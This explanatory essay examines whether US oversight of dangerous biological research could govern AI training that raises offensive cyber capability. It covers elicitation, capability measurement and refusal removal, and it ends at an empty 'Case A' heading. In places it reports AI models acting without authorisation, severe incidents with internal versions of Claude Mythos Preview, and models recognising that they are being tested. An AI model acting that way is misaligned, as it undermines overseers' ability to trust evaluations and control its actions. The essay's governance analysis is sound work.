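# Can dual-use research oversight govern AI training that increases offensive capability?

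## Dual-use research review and AI training in outline

Dual-use research is research with a legitimate purpose whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. The familiar examples come from biology. An experiment on how a flu virus might become more contagious can help health agencies prepare for a pandemic, but it can also help someone start one, so the United States reviews certain biological experiments before they begin. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model can pose a similar problem. If a developer trains a model to find software flaws so that the software's owners can repair them, the model can also find flaws for an attacker. Some proposals for governing such training borrow from the oversight of biological research, and judging them takes some knowledge of both fields.

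### Two meanings of "dual use"

In arms control, "dual use" describes civilian technology that armed forces could also use. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of the US export regulations, which define a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-related ones. In research ethics, the term usually contrasts benefit with harm, whoever the user is. The US National Research Council used the term in both senses in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), though its main worry was that bioterrorists could also use techniques developed for human betterment.

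What a rule can cover depends on which meaning of "dual use" it adopts. Export controls follow the arms-control meaning, so they apply when a listed item or its technical data goes abroad or to a foreigner. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the lawyers Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin explained that such controls do not cover dangerous findings that US citizens share with one another inside the country, and that they largely exempt unrestricted research intended for publication. The review of dangerous biology exists to cover civilian laboratories that publish dangerous results for good reasons, without exporting anything to an army. From here on, "dual use" refers to the contrast between benefit and harm.

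That contrast alone is far too broad. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of a kitchen knife, which has good and bad uses but which nobody thinks a committee should review. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. US policy narrowed in a similar way over about three years.

### From the Fink report to the policy of 2026

The National Research Council's 2004 study is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. Alarm over the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001 prompted the study, as did disputes over three published experiments, including the engineering of a mousepox virus and the synthesis of poliovirus. The committee found that existing rules on genetic engineering protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from exposure but did not address misuse. No body, in the United States or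 internationally, had the authority to weigh the risk of misuse against the benefits before an experiment began.

To fill that gap the Fink report named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that ought to go to review first. They were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- give a microbe resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
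- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- make a biological agent or toxin usable as a weapon.

The first reviewers would be the Institutional Biosafety Committees, local panels at some 400 US institutions that already checked recombinant DNA work under guidelines dating from the 1970s. They would review experiments regardless of who funded them. The committee preferred self-governance to regulation because it thought each case needed expert scientific judgment, and it insisted that the list should not become a category of "sensitive but unclassified" research. It had limited the list to microbes because they seemed the most imminent threat, and it expected later versions to cover much more.

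The government adopted one recommendation in 2005, when it created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board proposed a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern" (DURC), to stress that only a small set of experiments should cause serious worry. The category covers research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could use directly against public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The National Academies trace the category to the board's 2007 paper, although Grinbaum and Adomaitis credit this definition to the Fink report.

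The system's first hard case came in 2011. Two federally funded research projects had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals. In nature the virus seldom spread from person to person, but the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that about 60% of infected people died. In December 2011 the advisory board unanimously recommended against publishing the two papers unless the authors cut parts of their methods. In March 2012 it reversed itself and recommended publishing revised versions. By then it had learned more about the research, and the government had turned out to have no power to make anyone withhold those parts. The altered viruses already existed, so the board could influence only how much the journals printed.

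Later experience suggests that publication is a poor stage at which to stop dual-use research. An editor of *Nature* told the National Academies that six papers in 2015 and 2016 had needed a technical assessment of their risk, and that the journal had rejected none of them because of it. The White House knew of no agency that had used voluntary redaction under its 2012 policy. Most of the effort therefore went into earlier stages, through a series of policies that the National Academies and the Congressional Research Service describe.

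| Policy | Research in scope | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federally funded work with any of 15 listed agents and toxins, if it also fits one of seven types of experiment | The researcher makes a first assessment of risk and, where necessary, agrees a plan with the funding agency to reduce it |
| 2014 | The same work, seen from the side of the institution | Each institution sets up its own review entity to examine projects and follow the plans |
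| 2017 | Federally funded work likely to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential | Departments review proposals before they fund them |
| 2024 | Both kinds of work, with a much longer list of agents | One framework with two categories, meant to replace the earlier policies |

Between the 2014 and 2017 entries, the government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014. In genetics the term covers any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but in policy it came to mean work that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. The 2017 guidance created a way to resume such work, but only one department, Health and Human Services, ever set up a review under it.

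Speakers at the National Academies' meetings called the approach of 2012 and 2014 both too broad and too narrow. It covered much harmless work with the 15 listed agents and missed dangerous experiments with unlisted ones. The U.S. Government's replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), defines dangerous research by its outcome and possible consequences for society instead of by a list of agents. It bars federal funding for such research and sends borderline proposals to an independent panel. The NIH, in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), called this the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

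Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the new policy's seven outcomes already appeared in the Fink report, and they match the seven experiment types of 2012 even more closely. Over 22 years, the government lengthened its list of microbes and then dropped it, and moved from advice to prohibition, but its description of a dangerous result hardly changed. This is some reason to think that a description of results would be the most useful thing for another field to borrow.

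The system's reach has also stayed limited, because its obligations come mainly with federal funding. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

### Biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use review

Three kinds of protection apply to dangerous research, though discussions often conflate them. Biosafety covers the practices, equipment and buildings that keep a pathogen from accidentally infecting a laboratory worker or escaping. Biosecurity covers guarding, registering and accounting for dangerous material so that nobody steals or deliberately releases it. Dual-use reviewers consider whether a project should go ahead and, if so, how much of it the researchers should publish. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) uses the same division.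 It rests on biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research, according to SCI's *WHO Framework sets out to mitigate risks and unlock benefits*.

The best-known part of biosafety is its scale of four laboratory levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below. Level 1 is for microbes that do not make healthy adults ill, and level 4, with its sealed suits or cabinets, is for agents such as Ebola virus. The levels are easy to confuse with the NIH's four risk groups, which classify the organisms themselves. Group 4, for instance, holds agents that are likely to cause serious or lethal disease and for which treatment is not usually available. The institution and the lead researcher choose the biosafety level together, based on both the organism and the type of experiment, so growing a virus in quantity may call for a higher level than testing a patient's sample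 for it. According to Tradeline, a trade publisher, the standard US manual lists the steps as identifying the hazards of the agent, then those of the procedure, and then choosing the level. Some AI developers have since modelled their own safety tiers on this scale.

The CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes itself as advisory, although some agencies make their grants conditional on following it. Biosecurity rules have more legal force. The Federal Select Agent Program requires anyone who holds a listed agent or toxin to register, and according to its 2023 report, 226 organisations and 8,599 people had done so.

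The bird flu dispute shows why neither containment nor background checks can replace dual-use review. Even if both laboratories had contained their viruses perfectly and checked everyone with access, a reader could still have learned from the papers how to make the virus transmissible.

Dual-use review depends on someone, normally the researcher, noticing that a project needs it. The WHO warns in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers may not recognise when their work has dual-use potential. Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford, told the National Academies much the same about his colleagues, few of whom knew of the advisory board.

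### How a developer trains a model

A language model takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A large model has many billions of weights, which start out as random values.

In initial training the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and has it guess each next fragment. A formula turns each guess into an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the fragment that really came next:

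error = −ln *p*

A model that gave the right fragment a probability of one half has an error of about 0.7; if it gave only one in a hundred, the error is about 4.6. For each weight the training program then works out how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

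The program repeats this over trillions of fragments. The model learns whatever helps it predict the text, including rules of grammar and facts of chemistry that nobody entered by hand. This is how one procedure can produce a single model that translates, writes code and teaches biology passably well.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, chosen to suit the model to a purpose such as answering questions politely or reading medical records. It costs far less than initial training, and anyone who has the model's weights can do it.

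Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, without example answers to copy. The developer builds a training environment, which is a set of simulated tasks and tools. For example, the model might get a faulty program, a command line and an instruction to repair the fault. The model makes many attempts, and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of action that scored well more likely. Because the developer specifies what counts as success but not how to achieve it, the model may find methods that nobody anticipated.

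During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Checkpoints let the developer resume training after a hardware failure and let researchers compare stages. Each checkpoint is also a usable model that someone can obtain by copying the file, so a long run leaves a series of models of differing ability.

### The parallel

A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's weights, whether by initial training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Some runs increase the model's offensive capability, meaning its ability to attack computer systems or make weapons, or to materially help someone else do so. Could the review process developed for dangerous biological research govern those runs?

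The idea relies on an analogy that treats a training run as the experiment and the model's weights as the pathogen. A biologist changes an organism and ends up with one that can do something new, and a developer does the same with a set of weights. In both cases, the product remains after the work is finished and can spread beyond the place where it was made. Both kinds of work also produce knowledge. The bird flu teams had a paper as well as a virus, and a developer has the weights and the recipe (the data, environments and graders) that someone else could use to train a similar model.

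Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue for treating powerful generative AI as dual-use research of concern. They address the objection that dangerous microbes usually exist in nature, whereas people build AI systems. They reply that the altered bird flu viruses did not exist in nature either, and reviewers rightly worried about them. This answers the objection, since a committee can review an artificial hazard as well as a natural one, but it addresses only where the hazard comes from. Oversight of biological research also rests on three other assumptions: a researcher can say beforehand what an experiment is likely to produce, the dangerous product has a physical location, and the harmful uses of a result can be separated from the benefits that justify it. Whether those assumptions hold for a training run is a harder question.

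The 2026 policy leaves open whether dual-use research oversight can govern AI training that increases offensive capability. It applies when computational work leads to a plan to create or modify a dangerous agent. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including model development, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. For other computational research, it directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to convene a group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet.

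## How US review of dangerous biology works

Under the 2026 policy, a researcher who applies for federal life-sciences funding must first predict what the work might produce. Her institution and the funding agency check the prediction, and she must revise it if the experiments turn out differently. For example, a virologist at a US university might want to study how an animal virus could adapt to a new host species. How likely a dangerous result seems before she starts largely determines whether the government can fund her and how many people must examine the proposal first.

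### What counts as dangerous

Two conditions make research "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) in the U.S. Government policy. The work, which must involve a biological agent, has to seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful;
- disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of immunisation against it;
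- making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it evade detection;
- making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to the agent;
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Dangerous information can also count as a harmful effect. "Biological agent" covers almost any microbe, toxin or infectious component that can cause disease or spoil food, water or equipment. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of ordinary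 biological molecules.

The definition covers more than what a researcher intends. "Substantial risk" includes foreseeable side effects, and "achieves" covers results that nobody foresaw. The virologist's project could therefore not meet the definition on the day of the award but meet it six months later.

A separate class, "potential DGOF", covers research that could lead to one of the same outcomes, with the same scale of consequences. Under the policy, an outcome "has the potential" to occur if experts in the relevant science would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome they consider technically possible yet highly unlikely does not count. Research whose consequences could be serious therefore has three possible classifications.

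| How experts see a listed outcome | Class | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Possible but highly unlikely | Neither category | Ordinary process |
| Non-trivial likelihood | Potential DGOF | Allowed only after independent review |
| Substantial risk, or the outcome is the aim or has already happened | DGOF | Prohibited |

The policy describes the judgment that separates the first two rows, but it does not define "substantial risk", which separates a reviewable project from a forbidden one. Suppose the virologist's colleagues put the chance of a dangerous adaptation at 5%. That is surely non-trivial. Whether it is also substantial may depend on whether the worst case is a sick flock or a pandemic, and the policy has no rule for weighing likelihood against severity.

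### From attestation to award

Before submitting the proposal, the virologist herself must make the first decision on whether it meets either definition and confirm that decision in writing. She has to consider biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks, although the policy does not explain the last. NIH also made researchers responsible for identifying covered work when it was preparing to implement the 2024 policy.

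If she thinks the work may qualify, she and her university's institutional review entity must complete an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before the proposal goes to the agency. The entity needs at least five members with enough life-sciences expertise to judge such research, and none may have a conflict of interest. The government encourages but does not require universities to include local community members. Some existing committees have none. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), written for the earlier rules, forms the entity from the university's biosafety committee but leaves out that committee's community members. A designated official at the institution also certifies every application for federal funds, including those that report no concern.

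The funding agency then checks each proposal it is considering and can flag research the university missed. If it wants to fund a potential DGOF project, it requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. With this order, nobody has to write a long assessment of a proposal that would have failed on scientific merit.

The mitigation plan must include changes to the experiments that ensure no DGOF research takes place. It also covers safeguards such as cybersecurity, restricted access to laboratories and materials, and disclosure to journals before the researchers submit a manuscript. Under the policy's definition, the plan is not a way to allow DGOF research, or even potential DGOF research. This seems to conflict with the funding rules, which allow potential DGOF research after review. The most sensible reading is that reviewers are supposed to redesign a project until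 the dangerous outcome is no longer a serious prospect. For the virologist, this might mean using a weakened relative of the virus, if that could still answer her question.

Her assessment and plan go to the independent review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to include officials and experts in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies will have an opportunity to contribute what they know. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the materials "to the extent practicable", so the 90 days are a target and do not include the time spent preparing the assessment. (Whether such a period could suit AI development is a separate matter.)

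Agency heads may ask for an expedited review only if the research's expected benefits exceed its risks and the research is either necessary to respond to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or critical to national security. They must first consult the White House science adviser and the national security adviser. The panel should finish the expedited review within 30 days.

The panel is only partly independent. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and it can only make recommendations to the agency, which decides. Reason (2025) reports that biosafety advocates would prefer oversight from outside the department that pays for the research, which would take an act of Congress. Two bills introduced in March 2025 would create a board with the power to approve funding, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office,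 which examines federal programmes for Congress.

### After the award

After the virologist receives her grant, the university's review entity must evaluate the project at least once a year. It checks that she is following the mitigation plan and that the plan still suits the work. The funding agency must approve any changes to the plan, and the virologist must tell the agency if her aims or key staff change.

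A researcher should also halt an ordinary project when it begins to look like potential DGOF, analyse the risks with the review entity and inform the agency. If a project has already passed independent review, the researcher should halt it when new results or circumstances make it riskier, and the agency then considers whether the plan needs changing. If any project, reviewed or not, may meet the definition of DGOF itself, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

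This relies on researchers to report against their own interest, since they may lose a grant if their work is halted. As a check, the independent body may audit a random sample of each year's negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their work falls outside the definitions. The policy caps the sample at 25% and sets no minimum. At least three-quarters of the attestations would therefore go unaudited, although the agency would have looked at every proposal it was considering for funding.

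Heavy penalties partly make up for that. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. These penalties can apply to a failure to recognise and report DGOF research that nobody had anticipated, as well as to a deliberately false attestation.

A false attestation may also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money by deception. The government must prove that the falsehood was material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. The policy calls for every life-sciences award to include a term confirming that compliance is material, which makes this easier to prove. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a law firm's analysis,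 counts this liability among the significant risks for institutions. An honest but mistaken prediction should not lead to liability, because the Act requires knowledge or reckless disregard. The virologist could still lose her funding over the mistake, so if she is unsure, she has good reason to declare the project or drop it.

### What existed by late November 2026

The policy gave the agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their review entities, appoint their contact officials and develop annual training. The agencies' deadline for guidance is somewhat unclear, because another passage of the policy gives departments until January to issue their implementation guidance.

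The guidance appears to be late. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* is a running list of regulatory changes for the school's researchers. Its 24 November version includes NIH notices as recent as 16 November but still advises institutions to watch for guidance on this policy. Its entry on the policy does not mention a review body either. The agencies may have created one anyway, but a public-facing body would be of little use if the public did not know about it.

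The delay affects research that is already on hold. In June 2025, after an executive order the previous month, NIH suspended funding for projects it considered dangerous. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that flagged projects can enter the new process only when both the guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Universities may also have to adapt to new biosafety rules. A draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the agency's long-standing guidelines on recombinant DNA with rules for all biohazards and give local biosafety committees a stronger role.

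### From a list of agents to a judgment of risk

Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, the virologist could have checked whether her virus was on the list of 15 agents and toxins and, if it was not, ignored both policies. The 2026 policy replaces that check with a judgment about outcomes. The government calls this a risk-based approach.

The main advantage of a risk-based definition is that it can cover a danger before anyone lists it. Lists tend to lag behind events. GAO notes that in November 2021 the government added certain laboratory-made combinations of the SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to its register of select agents. By then the pandemic was well into its second year. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the new policy, argues that no number of lists could cover everything biology will produce, so there must be room to judge case by case. The policy's definition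 applies to any biological agent, known or newly made, although purely computational work is mostly exempt.

Longer lists had not solved the problem. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the 2024 policy "vastly expands" the agents, toxins and types of experiment that need review and places substantial new burdens on institutions. Reason reports that the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect, and the executive order of May 2025 led to its replacement.

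Researchers can no longer get a quick and nearly indisputable answer about whether their work is covered. Two people who consult the same list will agree on whether it names a virus, but they may disagree about how likely an experiment is to make the virus more transmissible. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must now evaluate all their life-sciences research against the definitions, including much that nobody suspects of being dangerous. The change also makes violations harder to prove. An inspector can establish that a laboratory held a listed agent, but showing that a scientist should have foreseen an outcome requires the judgment of other scientists, who may disagree.

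Lists also make it possible to count the research they cover. NIH officials told GAO that they had supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents. Nobody can count the projects in a risk-based category until people have classified them, and the count will then depend on how they made those classifications.

The government still uses a list to decide who must register dangerous agents. This makes sense because a laboratory knows which agents it has, but predicting the result of an experiment is a different task. The move from lists to prediction matters to anyone who wants to apply this system to AI, because a developer may have no dangerous item to look up before training. The developer would then have to rely on the kind of prediction that the 2026 policy now requires of biologists.

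### How earlier reviews performed

Under the 2017 framework, funding agencies had to predict whether a proposal would involve an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. If they "reasonably anticipated" that it would, they had to refer it to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

According to GAO's 2026 audit, NIH had sent only four projects for departmental review from the time the reviews began to July 2025. Researchers modified three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. This contradicts Reason's claim that the panel had let almost all its projects proceed without modification. For two of the four, the reviewers recommended changes that would increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but they found no feasible, less risky way to answer the same scientific question.

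So the panel did affect the projects that reached it, but it is harder to tell whether the right projects reached it. It received four referrals, while NIH supported 200 to 300 projects with listed agents each year. That would come to well over a thousand between December 2017 and June 2024, though some projects may be counted more than once. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the larger one includes any work with those agents, whether or not the experiment made them more dangerous.

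A low number of referrals could also mean that the system worked at an earlier stage. At the NIH institute that funds most infectious-disease research, a committee decided whether a proposal needed departmental review. If it did, the researchers could go ahead with the review, remove or modify the work that had triggered it, or submit a new proposal. Some scientists may have dropped a risky experiment at this point, so it was never counted. NIH staff may also have failed to recognise some experiments that deserved a referral.

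GAO could not rule out the second possibility. In January 2023, GAO's *High-Risk Research* recommended that HHS develop and document a standard for "reasonably anticipated". GAO found that without one, the framework allowed for "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. HHS therefore had no assurance that it was reviewing all the proposals it should. Mary Denigan-Macauley, who directs GAO's work on public health, made the same point to the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know for its article *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. At the time, NIH had forwarded only three projects.

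The auditors also could not tell whether the panel had all the technical expertise it needed, because so little was known about its members, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. HHS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations to define the phrase and to publish more about the process, and by December 2025 it had not carried out either one. By then, though, HHS and other departments had implemented 49 of the 58 recommendations on pathogen research that GAO had made over a decade.

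In its 2026 audit, GAO was less critical of procedure and found that the HHS agencies' reviews broadly followed the principles of the standard biosafety manual. It mainly criticized HHS for sharing too little with the public. HHS agencies reported on projects and precautions to other parts of the government but did not regularly publish this information. Food and Drug Administration officials told GAO that they had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks. That might mean that the agency saw only safe projects or that its managers were lenient, and outsiders cannot tell which.

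No one can judge the reviews by the disasters they prevented, either. GAO found no literature identifying an outbreak that had definitively resulted from this kind of research, and seven of the eight experts it interviewed knew of none. The eighth believed that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Four of the eight said that the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses, and the other four disagreed. Reviewers therefore had to weigh risks and benefits that specialists disagreed about.

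The new policy addresses some of GAO's criticisms. The review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations. The test of "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by people with relevant expertise, is also more informative than "reasonably anticipated" and depends less on what one programme officer expects. However, the policy does not define "substantial risk", which now determines whether research can receive any federal money, and this could bring back the inconsistency that GAO found.

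### The dispute over the wording

Many scientists find the policy unclear, including some who want tighter control, although the U.S. Government presents it as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks the result could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how officials apply the policy. His remark appears in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases.

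The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy defines several categories of research too broadly, and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. It also called the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF ambiguous and noted that the penalties are high. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said he would rather the country invest in facilities and training that make the research safe than risk prohibiting work that helps detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre).

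Wain-Hobson rejects nearly all of this. He asks why NIH, which pays for research on infectious diseases, would want to discourage it. He thinks researchers should bear the main responsibility because they understand their experiments better than any government official can. He answers the charge that the categories are too broad by pointing out that they came from the Fink report.

That origin does not resolve ASM's complaint about ambiguity. The Fink report used its list only to decide which experiments a committee should review. If a description was too broad, the committee would waste some time on a harmless proposal. The 2026 policy uses much the same descriptions to decide what the government may not fund, so a broad reading can end a project and a narrow one can let a dangerous project through. Whether research is reviewed or prohibited depends on how likely the outcome is, and Wain-Hobson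 says little about that distinction except that he disagrees with ASM.

His case for leaving the judgment to researchers is stronger, since they know the most about their experiments. But the National Academies heard that many biologists do not recognise the dual-use potential of their own work, and researchers could also lose a grant by reporting a risk. Institutional review and the threat of an audit are meant to correct for both problems, but they can do so only if the reviewers can estimate what an experiment will do.

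Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, is confident that scientists can make such estimates. In an article that Wain-Hobson quotes, he recalls that Enrico Fermi calculated the chance of blowing up Chicago before starting the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942, and went ahead only because the answer was zero. Bhattacharya writes that federally funded biologists will now take the same care. But Fermi could calculate from measured physical quantities, and biologists have no comparable way to work out whether a virus will adapt to a new host. The policy requires only a judgment of what experts would expect. One of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought scientists could not predict the risks of this research at all.

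## What makes a training run one that increases offensive capability

A developer can predict whether a training run will make a model more dangerous only if "more dangerous" has a definite meaning. An offensive training run is one that increases a model's offensive capability, whether or not anyone intended it to. To apply that definition, a reviewer needs a way to measure capability and another model to compare with. A higher score on a hacking test is not enough to show an increase, because the score can rise for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned.

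### Measuring an increase

One model can get very different scores depending on how testers set it up. They may give it better instructions or more tools, let it try several times, or first fine-tune it lightly. Researchers call this elicitation: getting a model to show the ability it already has. A fair comparison gives both models the best set-up that the same amount of money could buy:

capability = highest score with any set-up that costs no more than a fixed budget

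increase = capability of the new model − capability of the comparison model

Suppose a model scores 10% on a hacking test because it refuses most of the tasks. With its refusals removed and good tools added, it scores 45%. The developer then trains it further, and the new version scores 50% with the same tools and no refusals. Someone who compared the first score with the last would attribute a 40-point gain to the further training, which added only five points.

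For fine-tuning, the natural comparison is with the model the developer started from. That does not work for initial training, because a model with random weights can do nothing, so every competent general model would count as the product of an offensive run. It makes more sense to compare a new general model with the strongest one that potential attackers could already use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They also warned that each release in a series might add little to what is already available, yet together the releases could reach a dangerous level. A reviewer therefore needs to know the model's absolute level of offensive capability as well as the increase.

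Whether a run counts as adding ability also depends on the attacker's assumed budget. A hundred dollars buys better prompts and a little fine-tuning, while a million buys much more training. The larger the budget, the fewer runs count, because an attacker could have reached the same result from the old weights. A sensible budget is what a likely attacker could spend.

### Four changes that training can make

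Training can give a model a new ability or make an existing ability easier to draw out. It can also remove the model's refusals or make it more likely to act without authorisation. Only a new ability counts as an increase under the definition above, although the other changes can also lead to harm.

It is hard to tell whether a training run added a new ability or only elicited an existing one, because light fine-tuning can change the weights without teaching the model anything new. Testers can check by trying to match the new score with the old weights on the same budget. If they succeed, the ability was already there. Failure does not prove that the run added it, because the testers may not have tried hard enough.

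Refusals are easier to separate from capability. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a model may be capable of things it refuses to do. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained for professional security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the advanced requests in an internal test, while Sol completed 1.5%. Switching off the external filters that screen requests raised Sol's rate only to 2.0%, so nearly all the refusals came from the model itself. Yet Sol did better on two tests of skill. One asked for reports on software flaws, and OpenAI thinks the specialised model lost points by writing shorter ones. The other asked the model to turn a browser flaw into a working attack, and Sol came first under the standard limit on steps. The jump from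 1.5% to 95.0% is therefore almost no evidence of how much better the model became at hacking.

Product announcements often present greater permissiveness and greater capability together. In June 2026, OpenAI described an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber as both "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The Decoder reported that the preview it replaced was mostly meant to reduce unnecessary refusals. Two models with nearly the same name could therefore come from different kinds of training.

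Removing a model's refusals matters more when customers can use the model only through the developer's servers, because the refusals then limit what they can do with it. Once the weights are public, anyone with modest skill can train the refusals away, so a reviewer should assume that attackers will do so.

A greater tendency to act without authorisation is a separate change, because it concerns what a model does when nobody has asked for an attack. This tendency can fall while ability rises. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's flagship general model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86 of 226 offensive challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber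 Threshold* (2026). The tendency can also vary between versions of one model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that nearly all the severe incidents with its Claude Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

Tests give weaker evidence about a model's tendencies than about its abilities. A working exploit shows that the model can write one, but a model that behaves well may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI worries about this, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

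### Three grounds for calling a run offensive

Like biological research under the 2026 policy, a training run can qualify because of its purpose, its measured result or its foreseeable result.

A training run's purpose could mean its immediate aim or its ultimate one, and these differ when a developer teaches a model to attack in order to protect people. If only the ultimate aim counted, almost no run by a reputable company would be offensive. The biological policy goes by the immediate aim, so it covers a virologist who sets out to make a virus more transmissible even if she hopes to develop a vaccine. The same reading suits AI, and it makes purpose fairly easy to check in reinforcement learning, because a reviewer can see whether the grader rewards successful attacks.

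Classifying a training run by its measured result often still requires judgment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit such flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on expert assessments as well as test results. Developers also can't measure a run's result until they have done at least part of the training.

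A result is foreseeable if an informed developer would have expected it, whether or not the developer wanted it. Recent trends make some increases in offensive capability easy to expect. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the rise to continue and planned as though each new model could reach High.

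It is easier to predict that offensive capability will rise in general than to predict how one training decision will affect it. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half before the initial training of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Wallace and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing gpt-oss with another OpenAI model trained without the cut, after training both not to refuse requests. The two models had similar general ability, and gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest.

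Five cases help to show where these grounds agree and where they do not.

### Case A: a model made dangerous in order to measure the danger

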